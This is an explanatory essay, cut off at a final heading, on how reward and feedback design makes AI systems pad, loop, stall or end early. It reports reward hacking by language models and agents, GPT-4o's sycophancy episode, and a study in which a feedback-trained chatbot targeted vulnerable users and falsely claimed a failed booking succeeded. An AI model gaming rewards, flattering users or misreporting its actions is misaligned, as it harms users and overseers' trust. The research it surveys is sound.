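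regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the highest return available from a state.

A robot is six steps from its goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the second has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. If the formula uses regret instead of reward, with lower regret counting as better, it predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

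Christiano and colleagues had noticed something similar in Enduro, a racing game. Their human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and agents trained on those choices beat agents trained on the game's own score.

Choices based on regret also contain information about endings. If each step were worth +1 instead of −1, approaching the goal would be a mistake, and people who chose by regret would prefer the clip in which the robot walks away. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such choices is enough to identify a reward with the correct optimal policies. On the delivery data without early endings, their regret-based method scored 0.999, compared with −12.7 for the usual method.

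The evidence that people choose this way is more modest. Roughly speaking, the regret model gave the choices people made an average probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. A more flexible model fitted slightly better than either. It weighted where a clip ended nearly as much as the rewards inside it, and where the clip began only about half as much as those rewards. People seem to look ahead when they compare clips, but not exactly as the regret formula describes.

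### An advantage that passes for a reward

A move's advantage measures how it compares with perfect play, and its regret is the advantage with the sign reversed. Suppose people choose by regret, but the software fits a number to each step to predict their choices as if they chose by partial return. A 2023 follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argues that these numbers are advantages, even though the software's designers call them rewards.

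Exact advantages would be harmless if used as rewards. The best move in every state scores 0 and every other move scores less, so no loop can have a positive total. These advantages amount to the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with the optimal value function V* as the potential. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) accordingly notes that maximising a learned advantage as if it were a reward still leads to an equivalent best policy.

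That guarantee depends on the reward's zero point being right, and the comparisons don't determine it. The table uses the corridor from the earlier examples, with a penalty of 1 point per step, and shows what happens if the learned rewards are all 1.5 points too high.

| Move | Exact advantage | Learned value, 1.5 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | +1.5 |
| Middle to goal | 0 | +1.5 |
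| Middle back to start | −2 | −0.5 |
| Round trip, start to middle and back | −2 | +1 |

An agent that makes the highest-scoring move in each square still goes straight to the goal, because the error raises every option equally. But an agent that maximizes its total score does better by shuttling. At γ = 0.9, shuttling from the middle square is worth about 4.5, while finishing is worth 1.5.

The follow-up paper tested how often this difference matters in 90 grids of three to ten squares. A program chose between clips of one or two steps according to regret, with or without random errors. Each grid was tested under all of these settings with 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons, for a total of 1,080 runs. The best policy was to end the episode in 60 of the grids and to keep going forever in the other 30.

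For each run, the researchers found the loop with the highest total under the learned scores. If that total was positive, they predicted that an agent adding up the scores would never stop, which would help it where continuing was right and hurt it where stopping was right. If the total was negative, they predicted the reverse.

The two ways of using the scores performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of those matched the prediction based on the loop with the highest total reward. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible. Treating advantages as rewards was therefore harmless in 93% of runs. But the researchers could not say what makes that loop's total positive or negative, so a designer can't assume the practice will be harmless in a new case.

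Including steps after the end in the comparisons helped here too, moving the highest score in each state closer to 0, particularly with more data, but not all the way. The researchers warn that an arbitrary bias towards seeking or avoiding the end often remains. In the 90 grids, subtracting each state's highest score from all of that state's scores removed every difference between the two agents. The researchers still advise against this, because it could change the best policy if people had actually chosen by partial return.

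### People don't follow one rule

Later work suggests that how people compare clips depends partly on how a designer asks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rewards in a delivery game, then tried to influence which clips they preferred. Showing people each clip's partial return, or its regret, made their choices follow that number more closely. Training people to calculate one of the two also worked. Changing only the wording of the question worked in some settings but not others.

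The training didn't always carry over to a new game. People learned a rule in the delivery game, then compared clips from a space game with different rewards. Those trained on partial return still followed that rule more closely than untrained people did, but those trained on regret did not follow theirs more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to work out. This is a problem for a designer who wants comparisons to settle whether stopping is right, because regret is the rule that provides that information.

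Even people who look ahead have to guess what the agent will do next, whereas the regret model assumes it will act optimally. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. A person who trusts a robot's balance might prefer a clip in which it takes a shortcut along a cliff, while someone who doubts its balance might prefer one in which it waits at a safe distance. The second person's choices could teach the robot to wait even if it could take the shortcut safely.

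Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to written reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. Their method therefore measures regret against how the model that wrote the text would have continued, without assuming it would continue perfectly.

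Their analysis also shows that preferences over single steps leave open more than one constant. A learned reward can contain an extra term

β(s) − γβ(s′)

where β is any number attached to a state, s is the text so far and s′ is the text after the next step. When people compare two complete replies to one prompt, β(s) is the same for both and drops out. When they compare intermediate steps, it doesn't. The term has the form of potential-based shaping, with −β as the potential, so it gives looping no advantage as long as β is 0 wherever an episode ends. Kim and colleagues report better results on mathematical problems and human preference data, which leaves open whether their method affects delay.

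Chatbot training mostly compares single replies, where partial return and regret predict the same choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, comparisons of whole conversations are not yet widely used.

### Praise measured against the learner's habits

Live ratings can also be relative. A parent may cheer when a toddler manages one bite with a spoon and frown when a ten-year-old does the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested whether people rate agents this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

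The table shows the average rating for the first step of that detour, on a scale from −50 to +50.

| What the dog had done before | Average rating for the same step |
|---|---|
| Cut through the green | +9.8 |
| Taken the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Taken the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the dog's step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and criticised it otherwise. The researchers concluded that ratings resemble advantages measured against the learner's current policy, but the match isn't exact. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing neither better nor worse than before, so its advantage should be about 0, yet the people who rated that dog gave the lowest average rating of any group. People apparently also compared the dog's route with the one they wanted.

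If ratings were advantages of this kind, looping would no longer increase total reward. For example, a robot in the same corridor loses 1 point per step. It always moves forward from the start but sometimes turns back at the middle.

| Chance of finishing from the middle | Rating for finishing | Rating for turning back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +18 | −2 | −2 |
| 50% | +2 | −2 | −2 |
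| 90% | +0.22 | −2 | −2 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Praise for finishing is large when the robot rarely finishes and falls to 0 once it always does. The step forward from the start earns 0 throughout, because the robot already takes it every time, so a round trip always loses 2 points. At the middle square, the average rating is 0 in every row. With a 90% chance of finishing, for example, 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 2 rounds to 0. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses the general result that future advantages average to zero when weighted by how likely the learner is to take each action. A longer run therefore earns no extra praise on average.

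COACH, the learning method from the dog study, uses ratings this way. After each rating, it makes the rated action more or less likely, in proportion to the praise or blame. Each rating already compares the action with the learner's usual behaviour, so COACH doesn't need to predict future ratings. In one test, a researcher used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, which predicts ratings, learned only the three simpler ones.

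TAMER had trouble partly because the trainer gave less praise over time. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near a ball, and later rewarded it just once for staying. That single reward was weaker than the earlier ones combined, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise would have reinforced staying. But this trainer knew the method and reduced the praise on purpose, so the test doesn't show how ordinary people would fare as trainers.

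Outside such tests, people give less praise over time but don't stop. Trainers in several studies gave less feedback as training went on, though they may have been tired rather than convinced that the agent no longer needed it. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people still clearly praised correct steps after a week of perfect performance.

Shrinking the praise doesn't remove the incentive to loop. If all of Ana's ratings are halved, then at γ = 0.9 shuttling from the middle square is worth 2.37 and finishing is worth 0.5, so shuttling is still worth 4.74 times as much, the same ratio as before. To remove the incentive, praise for the step forward has to fall to zero, or the step back has to lose at least as much as the step forward earns.

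The harm that persistent praise does to COACH depends on how far back the method spreads credit. The robot in the test made a decision every 33 milliseconds. An ordinary reward of +1 gave an action from one second earlier about a fifth of the credit given to the latest action, so the learner was close to myopic. A special reward of +4 gave more than 80% even to an action from a minute earlier. That helps a trainer reinforce a long sequence of actions, but it also lets praise at one point in a loop strengthen the action that led back to that point.

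Shah and colleagues point out that if ratings are fixed rewards rather than advantages, COACH behaves as if γ were 1. They propose a version with proper discounting and prove that it works when ratings are fixed rewards, advantages, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. With fixed rewards, working means maximizing the discounted total, so the algorithm would still have an incentive to repeat a loop that yields net positive reward.

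The proof for ratings of 1 and 0 doesn't cover tasks that end. In the proof, the correct policy earns a 1 at every step forever, so any mistake can only lower the total. If ratings stop when a robot reaches the goal, it can collect more by moving back and forth beside the goal, as Ana's did. The new version did well with 1-and-0 ratings in a 10-by-10 grid, but that result doesn't guarantee success in tasks that can end.

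## Language models scored once per reply or step by step

Suppose a chatbot's reward model scores every reply 5 points too high. In standard chat training, each reply is scored once, so a 50-word reply and a 500-word reply get the same 5 extra points. The bonus therefore doesn't reward the chatbot for writing more.

The chatbot chooses its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. But every token scores 0 except the last, which receives the score for the whole reply. The chatbot therefore has to finish its reply to receive that score, whereas the filing assistant stopped receiving praise when it finished.

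Standard training also doesn't add up scores over a conversation, because each episode ends after one reply. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that this treats each reply as a separate decision, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between turns. The usual γ of 1 applies only between the tokens of one reply. The paper calls treating replies separately an unexplained choice for systems such as ChatGPT, which hold whole conversations. It removes the incentive to prolong a conversation for later scores.

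A chatbot trained this way may still ask a lot of questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chatbot that talks with patients, which the researchers trained in two ways. In one, it wrote a single reply to an existing conversation. In the other, it wrote up to four replies to a second model playing the patient. Both versions raised their scores with some of the same habits, including asking several questions at once and presenting questions as a list of options. The reward model overrated replies with such questions. Questions also keep a conversation going, but that can't explain why the single-reply version picked up the habit, since it could gain nothing from a longer conversation.

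### Why replies grow longer anyway

People who compare two answers often prefer the longer one, perhaps because it covers more, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that much of the rise in reward during RLHF came from longer replies. They also found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

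A reward model's preference for longer replies is different from positive skew in its scores. If the model adds 1 point for every 100 words, padding raises a reply's score even when the average score is far below zero. Padding gains nothing under a model that gives every reply the same high score.

The training algorithm can also lengthen replies. Many developers use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Adding 5 points to every score raises the average by 5, so the advantages stay the same.

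The bias enters when GRPO divides each answer's advantage among its tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains the effect and introduces a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. If two correct answers each have an advantage of +1 and are 100 and 400 tokens long, each token gets a push of +0.01 in the short answer but only +0.0025 in the long one, so training favours short correct answers. If both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the pushes are −0.01 and −0.0025. Each token in the long answer is penalised less, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. The paper found the same division by length in many open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm.

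*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to favour shorter replies when it trains only on correct answers, which are rewarded, and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers, which are penalised. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler training method similarly produced longer replies when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

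The effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) compared answers to 100 school-level maths problems early in GRPO training and found that wrong answers had grown from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct answers had stayed at 212.

Other causes may matter more in long training runs. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, found that replies kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered perfectly on its first attempt. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average reply length but brought little extra reward. The paper attributes the growth to a training rule that weights every token equally and so gives long replies more total influence. This explanation is less certain than the growth itself, because Dr. GRPO also weights tokens equally, but does so to correct length bias.

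### Adding up scores for every step

Scoring each step of a language model's reasoning can again reward delay. A process reward model reads the steps in order and estimates whether each one is correct. If training adds up these estimates, the language model can get a higher total by writing more steps.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first five steps, such as looking for a pattern and setting up a formula, scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Later steps contained only a symbol or a word such as "ready" or "nothing", and three of these scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13.

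The process reward model scored the filler far below the useful steps but above zero, so each filler step raised the total. At an average of 0.15, 34 filler steps add 5.1 points, slightly more than the 5 points that Gao and colleagues gave for a correct final answer. The reply in the example scored 146.42. The always-positive formula in imitation learning had the same fault, because it ranked moves correctly but gave bad ones a small positive reward.

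These scores contained no human praise. To label steps for training the process reward model, Gao and colleagues had another language model try to complete the solution eight times from each step. A step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A useless step can easily pass this test because it seldom prevents a right answer later.

The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems. Before training, it solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Rewarding only correct final answers raised this to 30.6%. When the researchers added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first pass through the data and dropped further in later passes.

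### Clipping scores and rewarding differences

Gao and colleagues tested two ways of changing the step scores. Their *Clip* rule subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a useful step that scored 0.97 gets 0, and a filler step that scored 0.12 gets −0.78.

Their *Delta* rule gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The last step earns nothing, and the second-to-last keeps its full score. For a solution with four steps, the total is

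(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ + 0 = r₁

The middle scores cancel, much as potentials do in potential-based shaping, so extra steps add nothing to the total. If we start counting from a later step, the scores after it also cancel, leaving only that step's own score. Delta therefore rewards each step only for its own score and for a correct final answer.

The table applies each rule to the five useful steps above, with and without the three filler steps. The last column gives the accuracy Gao and colleagues measured after training with that rule and a reward for correct answers.

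| Rule | Five useful steps | With three filler steps | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 4.78 | 5.23 | 11.2% |
| Clip | 0 | −2.25 | 30.3% |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 | 30.7% |

Using both rules together prevented the collapse and gave 31.4%, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the result from rewarding correct answers alone. On a larger math model, Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the combination scored 76.0%, slightly below the 76.4% from rewarding correct answers alone.

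Two simpler corrections were less reliable. One applied a penalty for each step, and the other divided the scores by the number of steps. When the researchers padded a correct solution by repeating its last sentence enough times, it scored higher than the original under both rules.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that adding the scores is itself the main mistake. They trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked individual steps of mathematical solutions for correctness. During reinforcement learning, however, a model gave all the scores.

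One reply produced during training had three planning steps followed by six working steps, some of them wrong. The scores for all nine steps added up to 2.54, but the six working steps contributed −0.17, so stopping after the plan would have scored 2.71. Models trained on the sum learned to plan without solving the problem, which shows that adding up step scores can lead models to stop too early as well as to continue too long.

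Cheng and colleagues instead valued a reply by its lowest-scoring step. They gave this minimum to the worst step and every step before it, and nothing to the steps after it. Adding a step can't raise the minimum, and lowers it if the new step scores worse than the rest. In Gao and colleagues' example, the filler would reduce the minimum from 0.93 to 0.12.

Each rule was used to train a 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, which initially averaged 39.5% across five sets of competition-level problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and the average had dropped to around 30% by step 80. With the minimum, the model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when rewarded only for correct answers.

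When the researchers also checked final answers on a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3%. Almost all of this further gain came from one of the five sets, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%.

### Replies with almost no steps

Using the minimum delayed the gaming of step scores but didn't end it. The 49.3% came from the best saved version of the model, but the same training run failed at step 270, when the model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. This kind of process reward model bases its scores only on the text so far, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Checking some final answers prevented this failure.

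In another version, the model put everything into one enormous step because the baseline subtracted an average score at every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step reply loses 1 point and a one-step reply loses only 0.1. Baselines usually remove the effect of generous scoring, but this one penalized each step.

Later projects ran into similar failures. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share marked correct. When the reward was divided by the number of steps instead, they put the entire solution into one step and scored 1 out of 1. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one process reward model led to empty or nonsensical replies, and another led to replies that stopped after a single step. Both results are the opposite of delay, but they have the same cause as the padding,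 because the number of steps affected the reward and the model controlled that number.

Checking final answers doesn't rule out repetition. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, training collapsed in only five updates when the model began writing long, highly repetitive replies that the answer checker marked as correct. Scoring such replies 0 instead of 1 didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the researchers' repetition detector missed.

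### Tying step scores to the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compared several process reward models by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model for mathematics. With two existing designs, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell. The replies became excessively long, and a measure of repeated text came close to its maximum.

Their alternative estimates hₜ, the chance that step t goes wrong if every earlier step was right. The step's reward is log(1 − hₜ), and the rewards for T steps add up to

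log(1 − h₁) + … + log(1 − h_T) = log[(1 − h₁) × … × (1 − h_T)]

The product inside the brackets is the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. If three steps have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 of being right, the solution's probability is 0.84. Ten more steps at 0.99 each would reduce it to 0.76. No step can add more than 0 to the total, so padding can't raise it.

Zhang and colleagues derive these rewards from potential-based shaping, but they don't reset the potential to 0 at the end. If they did, the rewards would cancel completely and leave nothing to learn from, because this version of the method has no other reward.

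Without checking final answers, the method reached 77.8% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 71.6% for training with an ordinary process reward model and 76.2% for training on checked answers. On a 30-problem competition from 2024, the model trained with the method solved 13 problems, and the one trained with the ordinary reward model solved 3. Adding checked answers to the method lowered its score from 13 to 10, which suggests that scores on such a small test are noisy.

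In principle, an empty reply would get the maximum of 0 here too. But accuracy kept improving during the reported training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to give empty replies.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related failure in a model rewarded for writing critiques of an answer that resembled human critiques. When the measure counted only how many of the human points the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. With a stricter measure, it eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers responded by telling the model that compared these critiques with the human ones to check for repetition first.

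### Agents scored for every turn or tool call

Researchers have also given step scores to agents that use tools to complete a task, where an agent that delays may never deliver a result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers, which included choosing, ordering and trimming shots and adding sound. The agent could take up to 100 turns and call several tools in each. A separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every turn −1, 0 or +1, while other checks scored the finished work.

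The researchers compared training on the finished work alone with two versions that added the turn ratings. One used the ratings for all 50 training updates, and the other phased them out between updates 20 and 30.

| Training | Average turns | Average tool calls | Runs that hit a limit | Average score for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Turn ratings throughout | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
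| Turn ratings phased out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

When the agent received turn ratings throughout training, it kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or space before committing to a result. Its turn ratings kept rising while the quality of its finished work fell. The ratings were still useful early in training, especially for adding sound and transitions, the longest of the four tasks, where the agent scored 0.201 without them and 0.293 when the researchers phased them out. These figures come from one training run per method, though the difference in unfinished runs is large.

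This is delayed completion, but positive skew can't explain it. Zhao and colleagues compared each rating with the ratings of other attempts at the same task on the same turn, so a judge who added a point to every rating would have changed nothing. They also credited each turn only for its own rating and the finished work, not for later ratings.

The judge's instructions suggest another explanation. A turn that uncovered new, relevant information could earn +1, while routine file operations and honest status updates earned 0. At each turn, looking at the footage again could therefore score higher than finishing. An agent can delay finishing in this way without planning ahead, by repeating the kind of turn that scores well.

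A model can also learn to delay without being scored at each turn. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. A program scored each run once, at the end. When that score measured only how many of the necessary calls the model had made, extra calls didn't lower it. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although only 3.15 were needed. About half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of runs it used up its budget without answering.

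The corrected rule also penalizes unnecessary calls. Suppose a question needs three calls and the model makes 18, including the three it needs. The first rule gives it full marks. The corrected rule combines the share of necessary calls that the model made (100%) with the share of its calls that were necessary (17%), for a score of 0.29 out of 1. Under rules of this kind, the model made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls on average and always finished within its budget.

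Other developers explicitly allow some extra calls. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), a model can make six calls on a task that needs four before a penalty begins, which leaves room for a mistake or two.

A judge that looks for signs of diligence may reward repetition too. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code could just run the same test several times. The researchers added a check that gives −1 for patterns such as consecutive repetition and 0 otherwise. The check never gives a positive score, so an agent can't gain reward from it by taking more steps.

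*AdaReasoner* (2026) averages the scores of all tool-calling turns, so five perfect turns earn no more than one. A formatting error on any turn reduces the entire reward to zero, so every additional turn risks losing it all. A reward can also discourage tool use too strongly. In *S1-VL* (2026), an early version of the reward gave full marks for using no tools, and the model stopped using them. The revised version gave no marks for zero calls, full marks for one, and progressively fewer for two or more.

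Scoring each turn can also do harm for reasons unrelated to length. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent with a simulated user and found that poorly designed turn rewards cut its performance by up to 14 percentage points. They traced the drop to rewards that didn't reliably distinguish good turns from bad ones and so pushed training in the wrong direction.

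## Chatbots trained on user reactions and continued use

A company with millions of users can train a chatbot on what those users do. They press a thumbs-up button, ask for a different reply, write back or close the app. Developers can turn these actions into three kinds of training signal:

- a rating of one reply, which ignores everything that happens afterwards;
- a rating of a conversation, which combines the ratings of its turns or predicts how the whole will go;
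- continued use, such as another message, a longer session or a return visit.

### Adding ratings up, averaging them or counting only the result

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a letter requesting a refund. The chatbot can ask two necessary questions and deliver the letter on its third turn. On a scale from −1 to 1, the person rates the questions 0.4 each and the letter 0.9. The chatbot can instead ask five more questions, which the person finds harmless and rates 0.3 each, before delivering the same letter on its eighth turn.

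| How training uses the ratings | Letter on turn 3 | Letter on turn 8 | Turn 3, all ratings 0.5 lower | Turn 8, all ratings 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them up | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Averages them | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Counts only the letter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Adding up the ratings favours the slow chatbot, even at γ = 0.9, where it totals 2.19 and the quick chatbot totals 1.49. The last two columns show that the person's generosity causes this, because the quick chatbot would win if a harsher person had the same preferences. Averaging the ratings favours the quick chatbot with either person, and counting only the letter gives no reason to hurry or stall.

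Averaging can still reward a chatbot for adding padding that the person rates above the conversation's current average. Mildly pleasant padding lowers the average, but adding a joke rated 0.8 to the short conversation raises its average from 0.57 to 0.63.

If a developer trains a chatbot to maximize continued use, that goal creates an incentive to prolong conversations, even if users never praise anything. Suppose a reply earns 1 if the person writes back and 0 if they don't. Even a chatbot that maximizes only the reward for its current reply would then favor a needless question over a finished letter, because people are more likely to answer a question. Subtracting 0.5 from both values doesn't change this, since the reply most likely to get an answer still scores highest.

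### Chai and the next message

Chai is an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its developers made continued use an explicit target. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a small reward model to predict whether a user would write back. For each reply, the chatbot wrote four candidates, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot.

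In live tests, this selection increased the number of messages users sent per session by up to 70%. A reward model trained on 12 million examples to predict whether users would write back lengthened conversations by 51%. One trained to predict whether users would ask for a different reply lengthened them by 21%.

Chai also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars, while 1.6% were one star. Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on these ratings. Predicting whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and predicting at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Predicting four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. If positive skew alone prolonged conversations, a reward model trained on these ratings should have had a strong effect.

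The skew had little influence because the app compared the scores of four candidate replies for the same turn. Adding a star to every score would not have changed which reply it chose. The modest gains probably came from avoiding bad replies, which is also how the researchers interpret them.

A 30-day test then compared three reward models with having none. Each figure is the change relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

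| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies users regenerated | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that lengthened conversations the most had the lowest user retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. Longer conversations and higher retention are both forms of "engagement", but they can conflict, so a developer who wants users to return has some reason not to maximise the number of messages they send in each conversation.

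These results concern extended conversation. Chai's users came to chat, so there was usually no task for the chatbot to delay.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Purely positive feedback can also shorten conversations. Users of Meta's AI app can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

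The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
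| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, and the 28% increase took them from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 replies. The chatbot became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Replies stayed about the same length. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye every time.

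This happened because people in the training data often left a heart as they finished a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues also scored each reply separately, and a chatbot trained that way loses no reward by ending the conversation.

Training on the same hearts could have produced the opposite behaviour if it had used their total over the conversation. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance of a heart, a goodbye has a 0.2% chance, and the conversation ends after a goodbye. Saying goodbye at once earns an expected 0.002 hearts, while giving three ordinary replies first earns 0.005. A chatbot trained on the total would put off its goodbye, or find a way to say it repeatedly without the user leaving.

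A heart is a reward with no negative counterpart, so feedback based on hearts is about as positive as it can be. Rewarding hearts led to both repeated behaviour and premature endings. Meta's result also shows the risk of choosing a signal because it correlates with retention. People who are enjoying themselves may leave more hearts and come back more often, but getting them to leave more hearts doesn't necessarily bring them back.

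The researchers' remedy was to lower the weight on hearts. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow goodbyes at the natural end of a conversation but discourage them in the middle.

### Thumbs-up data and the 2025 sycophancy episode

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

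In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this reward, together with changes involving the model's memory of users and newer training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company describes this as an early assessment, and it did not publish a test that removed only the ratings data.

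An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This sounds like myopic learning and is evidence about repeated behaviour. Neither explanation attributes the episode to a reward for longer conversations, and a chatbot can flatter someone in a single reply.

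*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how badly training on user feedback could go in principle. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on feedback from simulated users, each played by a second model that rated replies from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

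In one setting, simulated users with problems such as gambling or drug use rated the chatbot highly for encouraging the behaviour, and it learned to do so within a few rounds. When only 2% of users responded this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them while giving the other 98% sensible advice. In a variation with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the chatbot learned to tell them apart by their favourite colour, which was the only clue.

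This means that average ratings may not reveal the risk of prolonged conversations. If a chatbot trained on total praise could recognise unusually generous users, it could prolong conversations only with them. This is an extrapolation, because Williams and colleagues used conversations of only one or two turns, which left almost no room to prolong anything. They tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable.

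In one appendix, the paper describes adding up the scores for each turn, but in another it describes averaging them. This inconsistency is easy to miss, but it matters for length. Every score was at least 1, so the sum grows with every turn, and the two methods could give very different results in longer conversations. For example, two turns rated 6 score higher than a single turn rated 10 if the scores are added, but lower if they are averaged.

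One of their settings produced something like delay. The chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error. It often learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more information, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot lied less and discouraged bookings more. The chatbot was stalling to avoid the bad rating an honest answer would get, so generous ratings can't explain this behavior.

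### Choosing which version to release

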